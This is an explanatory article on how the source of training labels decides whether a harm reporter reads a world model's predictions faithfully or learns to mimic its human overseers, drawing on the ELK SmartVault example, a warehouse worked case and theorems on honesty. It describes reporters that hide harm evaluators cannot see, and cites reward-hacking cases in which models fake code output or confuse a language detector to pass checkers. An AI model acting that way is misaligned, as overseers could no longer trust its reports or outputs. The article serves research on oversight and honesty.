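# Training labels for reporters of predicted harm, and when they teach a reporter to simulate its human overseers

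## What is a harm reporter, and where can its training labels come from?

A harm reporter is a component of an AI system that reports whether carrying out a plan would cause harm. The system plans with a *world model*, a learned model that predicts future observations from past observations and a planned sequence of actions. A robot arm can use one to compare a hundred ways of lifting a box before it moves. The *overseer*, the person or process that judges plans and outcomes, relies on the reporter to flag plans that would cause harm. The reporter bases its answer on the world model's *latent state*, the internal numerical description of a situation from which the model computes its predictions.

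Engineers cannot specify by hand what the numbers in a latent state mean, so they train the reporter on examples. Each example pairs a latent state with a label, the answer that counts as correct. The *label source* is the process that determines the label. It can be exact facts from a simulator, inspection after the event, human judgment of a recording or human intervention, but these do not necessarily reward the same thing. A reporter that always matches the verdicts of people who watched a video may have learned to detect damage or to predict those verdicts, and the two skills lead to different answers when the video is misleading.

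### How a planner uses a world model

A typical world model has an encoder, which compresses camera images and other readings into a latent state, and a transition model, which takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, write the pair as

$$z_t \sim \mathcal{E}(z_t \mid \hat z_t, o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} \sim p(\hat z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t),$$

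where $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $a_t$ the action, $z_t$ the latent state, and the hat marks a prediction. The latent state in their simulations is a list of 544 numbers. Many world models add a decoder, which turns a latent state back into a picture of what the camera would show.

Planning is then a search over action sequences. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) gives a procedure that planners of 2026 still follow in outline:

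1. The planner draws a batch of candidate action sequences at random.
2. For each candidate, the world model rolls the latent state forward one action at a time, feeding each prediction into the next.
3. A learned reward model rates every predicted latent state, and the planner adds the ratings into one score per candidate.
4. The planner keeps the best few candidates, centres a new batch on their average, and repeats the rollout and the scoring for a fixed number of rounds.
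5. It returns the first action of the average plan.

The robot executes that one action, takes in a new observation and plans again. Scoring rules differ, and in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), the user supplies a picture of the desired result. The basic score is the mean squared difference between the encoded picture and the predicted final state.

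A planner can succeed often even if its scores are not a reliable guide to any single plan. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested two released world models by executing the action sequences that the planners had considered and comparing the scores with the outcomes. In a maze task, planning succeeded in 91% of episodes, yet the top-scored candidate at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random one. Replanning from new observations helped the planner succeed despite this. That is little help to an overseer worried about irreversible actions, because replanning can't repair goods that the robot has already broken.

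The search can run without a decoder, but a human needs one to see where a plan leads, and some world models don't have one. In *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey of 200 works on world models, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out that models built to predict abstract representations produce no readable images, and that only another learned system can interpret their latent output.

### The SmartVault, or why the predicted video is not enough

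Where a decoder exists, the obvious safeguard is to show the overseer the predicted video and let them approve or reject the plan. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a fictional example to show how this can fail. An AI system runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from theft. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not understand how to work the actuators. A learned predictor takes the camera stream and a possible action sequence, and outputs a predicted video of what the camera will show afterwards. People rate these videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for action sequences whose predicted videos rate well.

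Many of those sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop the robber, while another might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond on its pedestal. The predicted videos look alike and get similar ratings, so the search has no basis for preferring the plan that keeps the diamond. Without any intention to deceive, it can come across a plan that only makes the diamond look safe and select it simply because that plan scores well.

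More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend careful use of many independent sensors. But a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat all the sensors at once, and they think it is dangerous to rely on adding sensors to protect a diamond from one's own security system. They propose instead to extract the information that the prediction model already contains. Suppose a robber is going to tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond. If the model correctly predicts that image because of the tampering, then the tampering must be represented somewhere in the computation that produced the prediction, but the overseer lacks a way to read it.

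That inference is sound for events that change what some sensor later records, as tampering does. It is weaker for harm that leaves no trace in anything the world model learned to predict, because training then doesn't push the model to represent the harm. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, describe this limit for robots. If two real situations produce the same latent state, any rule that uses only the latent state and the proposed action must give both the same verdict, and it is wrong about one of them if only one is dangerous. They also cite results showing that an encoder trained to predict its own next latent state can discard features that matter for control. No choice of labels lets a reporter recover the missing information from such a state, so everything said about labels assumes that harmful and harmless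 situations produce different latent states.

### Truth, prediction and verdict

A *reporter*, as Christiano and colleagues use the word, is a component trained to read the latent state and answer a question about it. They imagined it as a second output attached to the predictor, sharing all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening. They set aside borderline cases and considered plain questions about concrete facts, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. "Will this plan crush the goods?" is a similarly plain question.

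The answer to even a plain question could track what will actually happen, what the world model predicts will happen, or what the overseer would conclude from the observations.

The first two answers differ whenever the world model is mistaken. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model whose training data never showed a robot entering a certain danger zone. When the model had to predict what would happen if the robot entered, its prediction showed the robot jumping out of the zone and into safety from one frame to the next. A reporter that faithfully relayed this prediction would wrongly report no harm. We can't expect training to give the reporter better knowledge of the future than the world model has, so the realistic aim is the second answer, a faithful report of what the world model predicts.

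A *direct translator* is a reporter that gives this second answer, stating in human terms what the world model itself predicts. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the translation with a simplified case in which both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The human's network has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's network has no such variable, but it may have one for every point in space that records what is there. The direct translator goes through the points, finds the diamond, and sets the human's variable to match. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, identifies learning this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

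A *human simulator* gives the third answer, which is what a human would conclude from the available observations. In the same simplified picture, it carries over only the first part of the video, the action sequence and the predicted remainder of the video, and reasons from these as the human would. It ignores whatever else the predictor has worked out about the diamond. Such a reporter can be an excellent model of an attentive and well-informed viewer, but it still answers that the diamond is safe if that viewer would mistake the fake for the real stone.

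The two reporters agree as long as the video shows the outcome and the world model predicts correctly. They disagree in a *hidden-harm case*, where harm occurs but the labelling process would conclude that it did not. Whether harm counts as hidden depends on the labelling process, so the same broken vase may be a hidden-harm case for people who watch a recording but not for a person who opens the crate.

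### A warehouse with 1,000 lifts

To illustrate these distinctions with numbers, suppose a warehouse robot picks up cardboard boxes and sets them on a belt while a camera records it. Its operators have recordings of 1,000 lifts. In 900 of them, the goods were unharmed. In 80, the robot visibly crushed the goods, buckling the box or spilling its contents. In the remaining 20, it crushed goods inside boxes that look intact on camera.

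| Lifts | Number | What happened | What the world model predicts | What a viewer concludes from the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods unharmed | 900 | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Goods visibly crushed | 80 | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Goods crushed inside an intact-looking box | 20 | Harm | Harm | No harm |

We make two simplifying assumptions for the table: that the viewer never misreads what the video shows, and that the world model predicts every lift correctly, with a latent state that distinguishes the 20 hidden cases from the 900 harmless ones. A direct translator would therefore flag 100 lifts, and a human simulator would flag 80. Neither assumption would hold in a real warehouse, but together they leave the labels as the only possible source of error.

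### Four places to get the labels

The operators could build a simulated copy of the warehouse and take the labels from the simulator. *Privileged simulator state* is exact information in a simulator, such as positions or contact forces, that the deployed system's sensors do not supply. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) took its failure labels from the simulator of each test environment, and Nakamura and colleagues used the exact position of a simulated car to label every image as a collision or not.

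They could also wait for the outcome and use a *hindsight label*, which a person or system assigns afterward from measurements or inspection. For example, a clerk opens the box at the packing table and notes the state of the goods. In robotics, the outcome of a grasp can supply the label. For *ContactGuard*, Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026) assembled roughly 250 grasp attempts for each of four tasks, each marked as a success or a failure.

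Labels can come from human judgments, as in the SmartVault story. People watch the recording or the predicted video of a lift, perhaps with the planned actions, and say whether they think the lift did damage. The judgment may be a yes or no, a rating, or a written description.

The last source is human intervention. A worker who sees a lift going badly presses the stop button or takes over the controls. The developers treat that moment as a sign of danger and uninterrupted operation as a sign of safety. Makers of automated vehicles collect records like these of *disengagements*, when a human takes over or the system hands over control.

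### What exists today

Simple reporters already run on real robots, as classifiers that read a latent state and output a failure score. The design of Nakamura and colleagues shows how much a planner can build on one. Their classifier $\ell(z)$ learns to be positive on latent states that come from safe observations and negative on those that come from failures. A failure that has already happened is of little use as a warning, so a second function looks ahead inside the world model:

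$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $\hat z'$ is the predicted latent state after action $a$. The value is negative if the state is itself a failure, or if even the best available action leads towards one. The researchers used this to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of sweets. Once someone has yanked the bag too hard the sweets will fall out whatever the arm does next, and the filter has to step in before that point.

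ContactGuard comes closer to the harm reporter described above because it evaluates one specific plan. Zheng and colleagues first trained a world model on robot recordings without any outcome labels and froze it. They then fitted a small linear classifier to the latent state the model predicts for just after the gripper closes. In operation, the monitor runs the world model forward on the actions the robot is about to execute and aborts the grasp before contact if the predicted probability of failure exceeds a threshold.

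Mootz and colleagues sort such systems by where the safety labels enter training. The labels may train a classifier on top of a finished world model, as in ContactGuard. They may also be part of the world model's own training, which pushes the encoder to keep the information the classifier uses. Or they may train a separate encoder that works directly from the observations, leaving the world model unchanged. In the navigation task used to compare the designs, the separate encoder did best, refusing the fewest safe actions at the same permitted rate of missed hazards. It can be an excellent hazard detector, but unlike the other two designs, it does not read the world model's latent state, so it cannot reveal what the world model predicts.

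Much of this work also aims at harm that a camera can see. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* defines its failure labels as indicating "visible safety hazards", and Nakamura and colleagues likewise describe their target as visually observable failures. This focus is sensible for spilled sweets, but in the warehouse it would cover the 80 lifts and miss the 20.

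A failure score is also a single number, so it doesn't show an overseer what will break or whether the camera still shows the real room. For that, the overseer needs a translator that turns latent states into readable facts, and there is little research on such translators. Wang and colleagues audited the 163 papers in their survey that present a working system. Only six of these systems let a user query named objects or physical quantities, such as an object's position, mass or friction, while the model runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that a trainable module that decodes latent states into human-readable information may be the key to making them auditable, and report that no existing work has explored such a module systematically.

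"Systematically" is a necessary qualifier, because individual translators exist. In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) connected a robot's world model to a language model through a single linear layer, so that the language model receives predicted latent states instead of images. They fine-tuned the language model to describe what each candidate plan would lead to, such as the robot grasping a cup by the handle. On two tasks, lifting a cup and lifting a bag of chips, its descriptions matched the correct ones about 82% of the time by the researchers' own judgment. When they instead decoded the predictions into images and had a general-purpose vision model describe them, the figure fell to about 35%, though that model had not been trained on the tasks.

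The researchers wrote the labels for this translator by hand, as descriptions to go with the recorded observations. One failure they wanted to avoid was crushing the chips inside the bag. A camera outside the bag records where the gripper squeezes but not whether the chips broke, so the person writing the description has to infer that.

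## When does a label reward a reporter for matching the overseer?

During training, a reporter does well to the extent that its answers agree with the labels. The condition of the goods affects its score only through the label. Let $z_i$ be the latent state for lift $i$, $r(z_i)$ the reporter's answer and $y_i$ the label. The *training loss*, the quantity that training tries to lower, is the average disagreement over $N$ lifts,

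$$L(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[r(z_i)\neq y_i\big],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the answer and the label differ and 0 if they match. Working systems usually train on a smoother substitute for this count, but the count is enough to show which reporter a set of labels favours.

### Four sets of labels for the same warehouse

Of the 1,000 warehouse lifts, 80 cause visible crushes and 20 cause hidden ones. The world model predicts all 100 crushes. Suppose a clerk also opens the boxes later but looks only at the top layer of goods, and finds the 80 visible crushes and 15 of the 20 hidden ones. The table shows the number of training errors for the direct translator, the human simulator and a third reporter that predicts what the clerk will find.

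| Label source | Lifts | Direct translator | Human simulator | Inspection simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers of the camera recording | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| The same viewers, with the 20 hidden cases removed | 980 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True condition of the goods | 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| The clerk's inspection | 1,000 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

The viewers' labels are correct for 98% of lifts, but the human simulator still scores higher on them than the direct translator does. All 20 of the direct translator's answers that are marked wrong describe the box's contents correctly, and further training on these labels would teach it to stop flagging those boxes.

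If two reporters give the same answer for a lift, its label adds the same amount to both losses. Only lifts on which they disagree can separate them, and the direct translator and the human simulator disagree on the 20 hidden cases. If $k$ of those 20 carry the label "harm", the direct translator makes $20-k$ errors on them and the human simulator makes $k$, so

$$L(\text{human simulator}) - L(\text{direct translator}) = \frac{2k-20}{1000}.$$

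The direct translator has the lower loss when more than 10 of the 20 labels on which the two reporters differ are correct. The other 980 labels add the same amount to both losses, whether or not they are correct. Operators who ask their viewers to look harder at visible damage may therefore make the labels more accurate overall without changing the difference between the losses.

By the same calculation, true labels favour the direct translator only because the training set contains hidden crushes. If the set contained only harmless lifts and visible crushes, the true labels would be identical to the viewers' labels and couldn't be used to distinguish the two reporters.

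### When both reporters have zero loss

Operators can't delete the hidden cases, because they don't know which boxes to delete. But they can get the same effect by training only on lifts that anyone can judge, such as lifts of transparent boxes. Christiano and colleagues consider this strategy for the SmartVault. A weak AI operates the vault so that people can follow everything it does, and the developers hope a reporter trained on these easy scenes will also answer correctly in hard ones.

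The equal-loss argument is the objection to this hope, because both reporters answer every easy question correctly and so have zero loss. Which one training produces then depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to arrive at some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Christiano and colleagues think training could plausibly produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening and the reporter need only translate. But they have no argument that rules out the human simulator, and they don't think it's obvious which one training would find. Developers might try to favor the direct translator by penalizing the reporter's internals.

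If training favored the direct translator, a few label errors would not necessarily overturn that preference. In the warehouse, the preference would have to outweigh a loss difference of 20 in 1,000, or 0.02. Christiano and colleagues call the tolerable amount of error a "margin of error" and expect it to grow as learning becomes more efficient. They reason that if 10,000 examples were enough to train the honest reporter, developers could tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They also propose a loss that counts an answer as wrong only if a person judges it unambiguously worse than an alternative. With this loss, a reporter gains nothing by copying arbitrary quirks in how people phrase their answers, but it still gains by copying their confident mistakes.

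### A better label source has a better simulator

The clerk's labels correct 15 of the viewers' 20 mistakes. Scored against the clerk's labels, the direct translator makes 5 errors and the human simulator makes 15. The inspection simulator makes none, because it flags the 95 crushes that the clerk finds and not the five in the bottom layer. To learn to do this, the reporter needs a latent state that represents where in the box the damage is, and a world model that predicts the crush may well represent that too.

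Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the term *evaluation simulator* for a reporter that predicts the verdict of the labelling process. A human simulator is an evaluation simulator that predicts a human judge's verdict. A reporter can also simulate a contact sensor with a dead spot, or any other label source whose mistakes it can predict.

Christiano and colleagues met this problem repeatedly when they tried to improve the SmartVault labels. In one proposal, a human operator tampers with the camera and then labels the recording. If the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities, the operator might exploit one that an observer doesn't think to check. The operator's label is correct, so training penalizes a reporter that simulates this observer. But a reporter could simulate an ideal observer who checks for all hundred vulnerabilities.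 That reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. Christiano and colleagues next imagined AI assistants that expand human understanding, and again found a counterexample, a reporter that reasons as well as the best-assisted human could. Each improvement widens the range of harms that the labels catch, but some harms remain outside it.

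*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using the simulation. During training, developers tell a language model how reliable its evaluator is, over a range of reliabilities. In deployment, they ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. No training label came from an ideal evaluator, so a model that responds to this request as the best evaluator in the training set would have could fit the training data as well as one that answers as intended. The equal-loss argument therefore applies here too.

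### The reporter in a causal diagram

Friedl and colleagues prove formal versions of these arguments using *causal influence diagrams*, which are networks of variables where an arrow means that one variable influences another. Circles stand for facts about the environment, squares for decisions, and diamonds for the utility, the score that training is meant to increase. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the decision-maker has access to that variable.

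Their main example is an AI system that uses measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind to answer questions about the weather, such as whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers do not observe it, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the utility.

The warehouse has the same form. The condition of the goods, $Y$, affects what the camera records, and the viewers base their verdict $E$ on the recording. The reporter reads the latent state and gives an answer $D$. The utility is 1 if $D$ equals $E$ and 0 otherwise, so the condition of the goods affects the utility only through the viewers' verdict.

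A variable is *observable* for a party that has direct access to it when making a decision, and *latent* for everyone else. ("Latent" has a different meaning in "latent state".) Friedl and colleagues focus on variables that are latent for the people asking the questions, who can't check an answer against a fact they don't observe. Giving these people more data does not always help. In one example from Friedl and colleagues, a drone streams its laser scans to a human who cannot interpret them. The human and the AI have the same data, and the shapes of nearby objects are latent for both, but the AI may be much better at inferring them.

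### Truthful answers and honest answers

An answer is *truthful* in this framework if it is correct. It is *honest* if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. Formally, the answer $D=y$ is honest if

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=y\mid o)\ \geq\ \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every alternative } \hat y,$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes and $\mathcal{M}^A$ is its own model of the environment, which may differ from the true model $\mathcal{M}^*$. For a harm reporter, the world model provides the probabilities and the reporter puts them into words, so an honest reporter is a direct translator. One consequence may surprise an overseer. If the world model gives a crush a probability of 30%, the honest yes-or-no answer is "no harm".

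Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with two football referees who each make an honest but false call. The first relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and he follows them when they make a mistake because he lacks the information to catch it. The second has perfect linesmen but a bad model of the situation. He wrongly believes they took bribes, so he overrules a correct report.

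Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that exclude both problems. The observations must be sufficient to identify the true value of $Y$, and the agent must be capable enough. Under these conditions, the agent's best guesses are always correct, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that connects capability with knowledge. Let $\delta$ be the agent's *regret*, the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. As $\delta$ shrinks, the probabilities in the agent's model approach the true ones, with an error at most proportional to $\delta$. When the observations identify the value of $Y$, the true probability of that value is 1. Once the error falls below one half, the agent must consider that value the most probable.

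This supports the table's row for true labels, where the latent state distinguishes every crush from every harmless lift. Friedl and colleagues add that true labels encourage honesty even when the agent is sometimes wrong. If an infallible video review scores the first referee, he still does best by following his linesmen. A separate reporter, however, may learn to correct the world model. For example, if the world model predicts that a robot will leap out of a danger zone, true labels can teach the reporter to treat such leaps as a sign of harm. An overseer would probably welcome that, although the reporter would no longer be a direct translator.

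### What a fallible evaluator teaches

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make *learnable mistakes* during training. A mistake is learnable if the agent's observations make one verdict most likely and a different fact most likely:

$$\arg\max_{e}\ \Pr(E=e\mid o)\ \neq\ \arg\max_{y}\ \Pr(Y=y\mid o).$$

When a crush is hidden and viewers supply the labels, their most likely verdict is "no harm", even though harm is the most likely outcome. The reporter's utility depends on matching the verdict, so its best policy is to answer "no harm". Friedl and colleagues conclude that every *robustly capable* agent, meaning one that acts optimally on every distribution in question, is then a dishonest evaluation simulator. Inductive bias can't prevent this if training reaches the optimum, because the direct translator is no longer optimal.

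In this result, an agent counts as honest only if all its answers are honest, so a single predictable mistake in the labels makes the optimal agent dishonest. The inspection simulator counts as dishonest because of five boxes, but it is still a far better warning system than the human simulator.

Theorem 5.2 concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues use the example of a system that learns from a human engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. Even if all the labels are right, the system could have learned to predict either correctness or the engineer's opinion, and the two differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

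The proof compares two utility functions, one that rewards the most probable truth and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. In training, the same policies are optimal for both. There is an agent that optimises agreement with the evaluator everywhere, so it is optimal in training under both functions, but outside training it is wrong wherever the evaluator is wrong. If the training strategy does not favour any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce this one. This is the equal-loss argument again, and the table's row with 980 lifts is an example of it.

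### What the theorems assume and leave open

The framework assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that this sets aside the problem of translating between different concepts, which Christiano and colleagues call a crucial sub-problem. This assumption makes the two negative theorems more worrying, because they show that honesty can fail even when translation is trivial. But Theorem 4.1, a positive result, may not hold for a world model that has no variable for "crushed".

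Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also require that the agent's answer not affect the environment, except through the agent's own score. This holds for a reporter that people consult only afterwards, but not for one that can stop a lift, since its warning may prevent the crush it predicted. Friedl and colleagues mention that other researchers have partially extended the results to such cases.

The most important condition in Theorem 5.2 is indifference. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if it may output either one, "for all the developers know". A strategy that always produced an honest agent would still count as indifferent if its developers could not tell that it would. Friedl and colleagues describe the theorem more broadly in their abstract, as ruling out certainty for any feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. That goes further than the theorem, because training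 on behaviour alone may still have an inductive bias towards honest agents. If developers could establish such a bias, the strategy would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply.

None of the theorems gives a probability that real training will produce either kind of reporter. Theorem 5.1 comes closest, but it describes optimal agents. A small reporter trained briefly on 1,000 lifts may never learn the pattern in the clerk's five misses. Experiments would have to show how closely real models imitate their supervisors' errors. According to the theorems, developers who want an honest reporter need labels without predictable mistakes. They also need either an evaluator who stays reliable wherever they use the reporter or a reason to expect training to favour honesty.

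### Random errors have a different effect

The clerk who looks only at the top layer misses a quarter of the hidden crushes. Suppose a second clerk searches the whole box but misses a hidden crush one time in four, by chance. On average, the second clerk also finds 15 of the 20. The direct translator still makes 5 errors and the human simulator 15, but no inspection simulator does better now, because nothing in the latent state predicts which crushes the clerk will miss. A large reporter might memorise the missed boxes in the training set, but that would not help it with new boxes.

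More generally, suppose the label for latent state $z$ is wrong with probability $\eta(z)$. The true answer then has expected loss $\eta(z)$ and the false one $1-\eta(z)$, so the true answer is better whenever $\eta(z)$ is below one half. For the first clerk, $\eta$ is 1 for damage in the bottom layer and 0 everywhere else. For the second, it is ¼ for all hidden crushes. Both clerks make the same number of mistakes, but only the first one's labels reward a reporter for not reporting harm.

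Research on learning from noisy labels has studied this situation for years. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, call a method noise-tolerant if training on clean and on noisy labels gives classifiers that are equally accurate on clean data. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) still uses this criterion. If every label is wrong with the same probability $\eta$, a reporter whose loss on true labels is $R$ has an expected loss on noisy labels of

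$$\tilde R = (1-\eta)R + \eta(1-R) = \eta + (1-2\eta)R.$$

The noise adds the same constant to every reporter's expected loss and shrinks the differences between them, but it keeps their order as long as $\eta$ is below one half. With true labels in the warehouse, the direct translator makes 0 errors and the human simulator makes 20. If random noise flips 10% of those labels, the expected error counts are 100 and 116. The direct translator still has fewer expected errors, but the gap has shrunk from 20 to 16, so a small sample is more likely to reverse the order.

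*Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) extends the result to error rates that vary from case to case, provided that some classifier makes no errors on the clean labels. The direct translator meets this condition in the warehouse. The result holds for the 0–1 loss, the count of mismatches used here, but that loss is hard to optimise directly. Manwani and Sastry found that squared error tolerates only uniform noise and that the other losses they examined are not noise-tolerant.

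The choice of loss matters most for reporters that output probabilities. With the second clerk's labels, a reporter trained to give accurate probabilities learns to answer 0.75 for a hidden crush, which is the chance that the clerk will find the damage, even though the chance that there is damage is 1. With a threshold of one half, the reporter still flags the box, but an overseer who reads the number gets a prediction of what the clerk will find, not of whether the box is damaged.

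Experiments broadly agree with the theory. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) describes networks trained on handwritten digits with errors concentrated on particular wrong labels, such as the digit most easily confused with the right one. They did about as well as with evenly spread errors until the most common wrong label became almost as frequent as the correct one. *Label Noise* (2024) proves that training as if the labels were clean is nearly optimal in the worst case, even when the errors depend on the input. In practice, this meant fitting a linear classifier to features from a network trained without labels, a design similar to the ContactGuard monitor's. But if most labels for some kind of crush are wrong, even a near-optimal learner cannot discover the truth from those labels alone.

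Collecting more labels has the same limitation. If three viewers each independently misjudge a visible crush 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But when the box looks intact, all three make the same mistake, so the majority vote is wrong too. Automated judges can also share errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges are worth only about two independent votes.

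### The pattern of errors matters more than the rate

Gupta and Joshi study the training of language models with automatic checkers, where the difference between random and systematic errors has become a practical problem. The model writes answers, a checker accepts or rejects them, and training makes accepted answers more likely. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is correct. A systematic error depends on some other property of the answer or the question, such as a keyword or a format.

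Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both kinds of error on sums of decimal numbers. They added the errors to an exact checker, so they could always measure the model's real accuracy. Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", one model learned to write imitation code and make up the output. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training without the added errors, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey. When the trigger was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because the model could add the word and still do the sum.

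The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, above or below. When Egashira and colleagues allowed errors on only one side, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the final results were worse. Another checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so it rejected nearly everything at first. Training recovered because one model switched to Chinese and the other learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

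Random errors can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi report that one model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training without errors. A different model collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30% of the questions. They conclude that random errors mostly slow learning but can lower final accuracy if the training budget is fixed.

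These results carry over only partly to harm reporters. A language model writes the answers that the checker judges, so it can learn to trigger the checker's errors more and more often. A reporter trained on a fixed set of lifts can learn to predict the clerk's mistakes but cannot change how often they occur. The collapse that Egashira and colleagues observed has no direct counterpart in the warehouse, but in both cases the damage depends on whether the learner can detect a pattern in the errors.

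Whether a label rewards a reporter for matching the overseer depends partly on the learner. Friedl and colleagues define a learnable mistake relative to what the agent observes, so the same clerk's errors can be random for one world model and predictable for another. Suppose the second clerk's misses depend on fatigue. The clerk misses 2 of the 16 hidden crushes handled earlier in the day and 3 of the 4 handled at the end of the shift. If the latent state carries no information about the time, the reporter matches the labels best by answering "harm" for every hidden crush, which disagrees with 5 labels. If the latent state does carry that information, perhaps because the camera picks up the evening light, the reporter can answer "no harm" for the late boxes and disagree with only 3. A more detailed world model can therefore make the same clerk's errors learnable.

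## How good are human judgments as harm labels?

Most human labels of harm come from people watching recordings. A labeller can mark every frame in which something has visibly gone wrong, or give the whole clip one verdict. Frame labels suit a planner that scores individual latent states, because they tie each verdict to a moment. Clip labels take less work, but they don't show which part of the clip led to the verdict.

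People can also rate videos that the world model has predicted, as in the SmartVault story. This avoids damaging any goods, but the labeller sees only what the decoder renders. If the decoder leaves out a buckled corner, the labeller will call the lift harmless even though the latent state represents the damage.

Ratings tend to vary from one person to the next, so developers often ask which of two plans looks better. The usual way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model,

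$$\Pr(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}},$$

where training adjusts the scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ to fit the choices. Viewers who compare a hidden crush with a harmless lift see two intact boxes and pick either one about equally often, so the two lifts end up with about the same score. Adding the same number to every score also leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The scores therefore rank plans without showing where harm begins, and operators who want a threshold for stopping a lift still need some yes-or-no labels.

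### Harms that only people can define

For some harms, operators have little choice but to ask people. Nakamura and colleagues wanted their robot arm to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A person can recognise a spill at a glance, but the cameras don't show where the sweets lie inside the bag. The researchers argue that even with exact positions, someone would still have to write a function that picks out the failures among all the possible arrangements of gripper, soft bag, sweets and table.

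Whether an outcome is harmful can also depend on what somebody wants. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that sweeps clutter from a table. In one situation, it must keep objects out of a certain area, but its user may later want them gathered there. A sensor can measure where the objects are, but its readings can't determine which arrangement is the failure.

A harm label combines a judgment about what happened with a judgment about whether it counts as harm. Human judgment is a good source for what counts as harm, even where it is a poor source for what happened. For example, it is for people to decide whether broken biscuits in a box count as harm, but someone who has seen only the outside of the box has no special authority on whether the biscuits broke.

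### What the labels in latent safety filters record

Latent safety filters, the systems that stop a robot when its world model predicts a failure, show how such labels enter training. Nakamura and colleagues collect $N_{\text{safe}}$ observations $o^+$ labelled safe and $N_{\text{fail}}$ observations $o^-$ labelled as failures. They then train the classifier $\ell$ with a *hinge loss*,

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{o^+}\max\big(0,\ \delta-\ell(\mathcal{E}(o^+))\big)+\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{o^-}\max\big(0,\ \delta+\ell(\mathcal{E}(o^-))\big),$$

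where $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder and $\delta$ a positive margin. A safe observation adds nothing to the loss once its score reaches $\delta$, and a failure adds nothing once its score is down to $-\delta$. Without the margin, the classifier could reach zero loss by scoring everything as 0.

Because the loss averages over the safe and the failed observations separately, a rare failure label carries more weight than a common safe one. This changes the arithmetic of the warehouse. Suppose each reporter gives $-\delta$ to the lifts it flags and $+\delta$ to the rest, and suppose $k$ of the 20 hidden crushes carry the label "harm". The losses are then

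$$L(\text{direct translator})=\frac{2\delta(20-k)}{920-k},\qquad L(\text{human simulator})=\frac{2\delta k}{80+k}.$$

When we counted mismatches, the direct translator needed more than 10 correct labels on the hidden crushes to beat the human simulator. With this loss it needs only 2, because each failure label weighs about 11 times as much as a safe label. This helps only if the operators' viewers catch at least a few hidden crushes and no reporter can learn which ones they catch. If the viewers catch none, $k$ is 0 and the human simulator still has zero loss.

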